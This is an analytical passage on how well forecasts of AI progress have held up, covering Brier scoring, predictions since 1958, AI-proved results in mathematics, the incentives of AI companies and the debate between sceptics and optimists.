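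None of these dates has arrived, and the regulator had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by mid-November 2026. At the usual speed of phase 3 trials and approval, rentosertib would reach the market in early 2031, too late for the second date. The 2027 figure depends heavily on zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill that awaits a decision early that year. Several forecasters noted that one very successful drug could be enough, because a few drugs bring in most of the money. Others wondered whether older statistical methods would count as AI. If zasocitinib sells well, the score may depend more on that definition than on laboratory results.

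### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

In December 2025 traders in Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 13% chance that it would happen before 2027, and by April 2026 they had raised it to 29%. The list of conjectures comes from Wikipedia and includes the Riemann hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture. Someone might object to a Yes resolution because Alpöge helped with the Riemann hypothesis, or because the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture leaves the two-variable case open. If the market resolves as Yes anyway, the Brier score would be (0.13 − 1)², or about 0.76,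 for the December forecast and about 0.50 for the April one.

*Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question posed by clearthis and Caracoa, had a deadline of July 2025. Metaculus users gave this only a 1% chance. No AI solved one by the deadline, so the forecast earned an excellent score of 0.0001. Had the deadline been July 2027, the same 1% forecast might have earned nearly the worst score possible.

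We can therefore learn little about a forecaster from one result. If someone gives each of a hundred unrelated events a 13% chance, about 13 should happen, and this may have been one of them. A Yes is about four times as likely if the true chance was 50% rather than 13%, so it is weak evidence that traders were too cautious. Longer records are more informative. Over 64 early questions about AI, the Metaculus community averaged 0.207, which beats answering 50% every time. Even a long record can mislead if the questions depend on one another. Someone who underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics would have misjudged the questions about the Olympiad, the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis for the same reason.

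### Predictions since 1958

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They had some grounds for confidence. Two years earlier, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026), they and Cliff Shaw had devised the Logic Theory Machine, which proved some of the early theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

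No computer proved an important new theorem within the ten years Simon and Newell had predicted. In 1976 a computer checked the many cases in a proof that four colours are enough for any map, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had devised the argument. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, by itself. If that problem was not important enough, the first theorem to qualify might be the unit-distance result of 2026. Simon and Newell were therefore about 28 to 58 years too early, depending on what counts as "important", which they did not define.

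More recent forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 experts and 89 superforecasters together for a tournament, mostly about risks to humanity. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

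Models also improved faster than expected on FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems with answers that a computer can check. According to He, who contributed to the hardest tier, models solved about 2% of the problems at its launch in late 2024, and the organisers expected them to stay under 5% for years. Within months they were solving 10% to 25%. The organisers then added the hardest tier, on which the best score rose from almost nothing in April 2025 to about 90% by summer 2026. He also recalls that in 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would beat people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had beaten them at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. He and others took the prediction for a joke, since it rested on two data points, but it now looks slightly cautious.

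### Are forecasts worse for things that people must build?

These examples suggest that forecasters underestimate progress on tasks where a machine can check success and overestimate it where somebody has to build something. The table lists some of the clearest cases.

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: an important theorem within ten years | Decades late | Too hopeful |
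| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022: 2.3% to 8.6% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold-medal scores in July 2025 | Too cautious |
| FrontierMath's organisers, 2024: under 5% for years | 10% to 25% within months | Too cautious |
| Manifold, 2025: 13% for a listed conjecture before 2027 | At least one solved | Probably too cautious |
| Metaculus, 2026: Riemann hypothesis around 2035 | Proof checked in November 2026 | Too cautious |
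| Drexler, 1986: assemblers within about 30 years | None exists | Too hopeful |
| Nanofactory Collaboration: parallel assembly by 2023 | A company placed 18 carbon atoms in 2026 | Too hopeful |

The pattern fits six of the seven rows, but it rests on much less evidence than that count suggests. The four cautious forecasts all missed the same surge in AI's mathematical ability, so they amount to little more than one case. The two forecasts about building concern a single technology. Simon and Newell's forecast is the third case, and it contradicts the pattern. Checking helps only when a system can produce attempts worth checking, and although a machine could have checked the theorem they predicted, no program in the 1960s could find one.

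Another difference is that most of the cautious forecasts came from panels or crowds with no stake in the result, while the hopeful ones about assemblers came from people who had devoted their careers to assemblers. A fair comparison would need neutral forecasts, with deadlines that have passed, about factories, drugs or power stations, but the best ones are too recent.

Self-driving taxis may soon provide a neutral case in favour of the pattern. They accounted for 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. LEAP's experts predicted 7.3% for 2027, but Mayland predicted 2.2%, the share they would reach by doubling every year. He compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with one regulator after another. The case will support the pattern if he is right and the experts' forecast is too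 high.

### The argument from interests

Most of the boldest recent claims come from people whose companies benefit when others believe them. A promise to cure most diseases can attract investors today, and nobody can show that it failed until the 2030s. Critics conclude that such promises deserve little weight. That conclusion is reasonable if it means only that the promises are weak evidence, since we would expect company leaders to make them whether or not they were true.

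A company's interests can also affect when and how it announces a real result. IBTimes Australia notes that Anthropic's shares began trading in the same week as the Riemann announcement. Because of the flotation, Alpöge had asked Amodei whether he could announce the proof then, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *No, AI hasn’t officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet* (2026), De Domenico complains that OpenAI wrote that its proof "resolves" the problem before outsiders had examined it, though he agrees that the result could be historic. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) describes the companies' interest in mathematics as part of a plan to automate other work, with mathematics as the testing ground. He, who is much friendlier to AI, also thinks companies took up mathematics because they want to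 sell systems whose answers customers can verify.

An author's interests don't affect a proof that anyone can check. The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid whatever stake its author held in Anthropic. The argument from interests is strongest where outsiders can't test the claim, as with OpenAI's unpublished Yang–Mills proof or a prediction about medicine in 2036.

Company researchers don't always overestimate their systems. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the remaining Millennium problems, and the researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Hassabis had an obvious interest in his forecast of January 2025, but it was more accurate than the typical independent expert's. Critics can have interests too, since mathematicians stand to lose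 work and status if machines replace them. Those interests don't prove the critics wrong, just as a share price doesn't prove Amodei wrong.

A more useful approach is to compare people's claims with what they say when mistakes have consequences for them. Anthropic's share prospectus, where a misleading statement could lead to a lawsuit, was more cautious about cures than Amodei's post of August 2026.

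### When AGI fills the gaps in a plan

If an advocate says that a superintelligence would work out how to get from soft protein machines to hard diamond ones, critics object that the same answer could fill a gap in any plan that physics allows. The answer doesn't identify the missing steps, so nobody can test them or notice when one fails.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) makes a similar objection to the idea that AI will soon improve itself without help. Present systems pursue goals that people give them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code, and he asks what goal of that kind would have led to calculus or quantum mechanics. He thinks those who predict an intelligence explosion have to explain how it would happen, and he compares them to people who hope to make a living cell from simple chemicals.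 Biologists have made many of the parts, but reactions that work separately can fail when they run together.

In 2025, LEAP's more doubtful experts wrote that the Millennium problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that existing kinds of AI couldn't provide. Nobody could have explained in advance which idea would prove the Riemann hypothesis, so "AI will find the missing idea" would have sounded like an empty answer. Yet Alpöge and Claude found that idea.

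In that case, though, only ideas were missing. The answer is much weaker when a plan also lacks measurements, materials or a factory. Advocates could make it testable by predicting the intermediate steps. For molecular manufacturing, they could predict whether anyone will publish a complete atomic design for a rigid pump by 2030, and whether two independent groups will find that it works in simulation. Long before anyone could build the pump, the results would test the claim that AI can fill gaps in the design.

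### Counting failures as well as successes

People usually hear about the problems AI solved and seldom about those it didn't. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts 717 open problems in papers whose authors made substantial use of AI. Only 103 were still open and 93 partly solved, which leaves up to 521, or 73%, that the authors reported solving. This sample probably favors successes too, because people tend to write papers about the problems they solve. A language model assigned the labels from the authors' own descriptions, and nobody checked the proofs independently.

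A list of problems fixed in advance gives a very different figure. In 2026 Epoch AI collected 49 open problems, which mathematicians graded by importance before anyone tried them with AI. By autumn, according to He, ten (20%) had been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. The solved problems were six of the 22 graded "moderately interesting", two of the 18 "solid results", one of the six "major advances" and one of the three "breakthroughs".

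He claims that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. That figure comes from FrontierMath's hardest tier, where each answer is a single number that somebody already knows. For problems that nobody has solved, 20% is a better guide. That rate is still extraordinary, because mathematicians had not solved any of these 49 problems and the models had been working on them for only a few months.

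### Where the sceptics went wrong

Sceptics have also made confident mistakes. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said, as quoted in LEAP's report, that AI was still "very far away" from making a serious contribution to the Millennium problems. Fifteen months later, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described one of them as having "apparently been settled". One specialist on the LEAP panel had written that AI could get new results only by applying known techniques, and that those results would be very easy for top mathematicians. By May 2026 a contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have accepted the AI's paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". He also bet that progress was not about to level off, and over the following six months it did not.

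Even Claude underestimated its own abilities. thezvi reproduces an exchange in which Claude gave such an effort on the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days and called any answer above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

These mistakes count against sceptics who say that AI can't have new ideas, but they are much weaker evidence against those who say that drug trials take years, because results in mathematics don't test that claim. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the models' ability doesn't extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming, and that they might struggle to plan a wedding. People can also overcorrect. In the week after the Riemann announcement, traders betting real money raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to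 more than 50%. thezvi thinks the first figure was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and propose new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls such confidence irresponsible, partly because it discourages young mathematicians. He accepts that many of the AI results are correct, but thinks concepts matter more than theorems. For example, Niels Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that mathematicians still use widely, though few now read Abel's proof.

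The Birch Test could turn their disagreement into forecasts that can be scored. He and his colleagues proposed the test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch, for discoveries by AI. The system must make the discovery without human steering, and the result must be clear enough to state as a conjecture and interesting and hard enough for mathematicians to work on. He writes that no major conjecture has yet passed. His best candidate, a pattern in elliptic curves that looks like a flock of starlings when plotted, fails because he and his colleagues guided the search. Tsimerman would presumably give a high probability that a major conjecture will pass before 2030, and Klainerman a low one.
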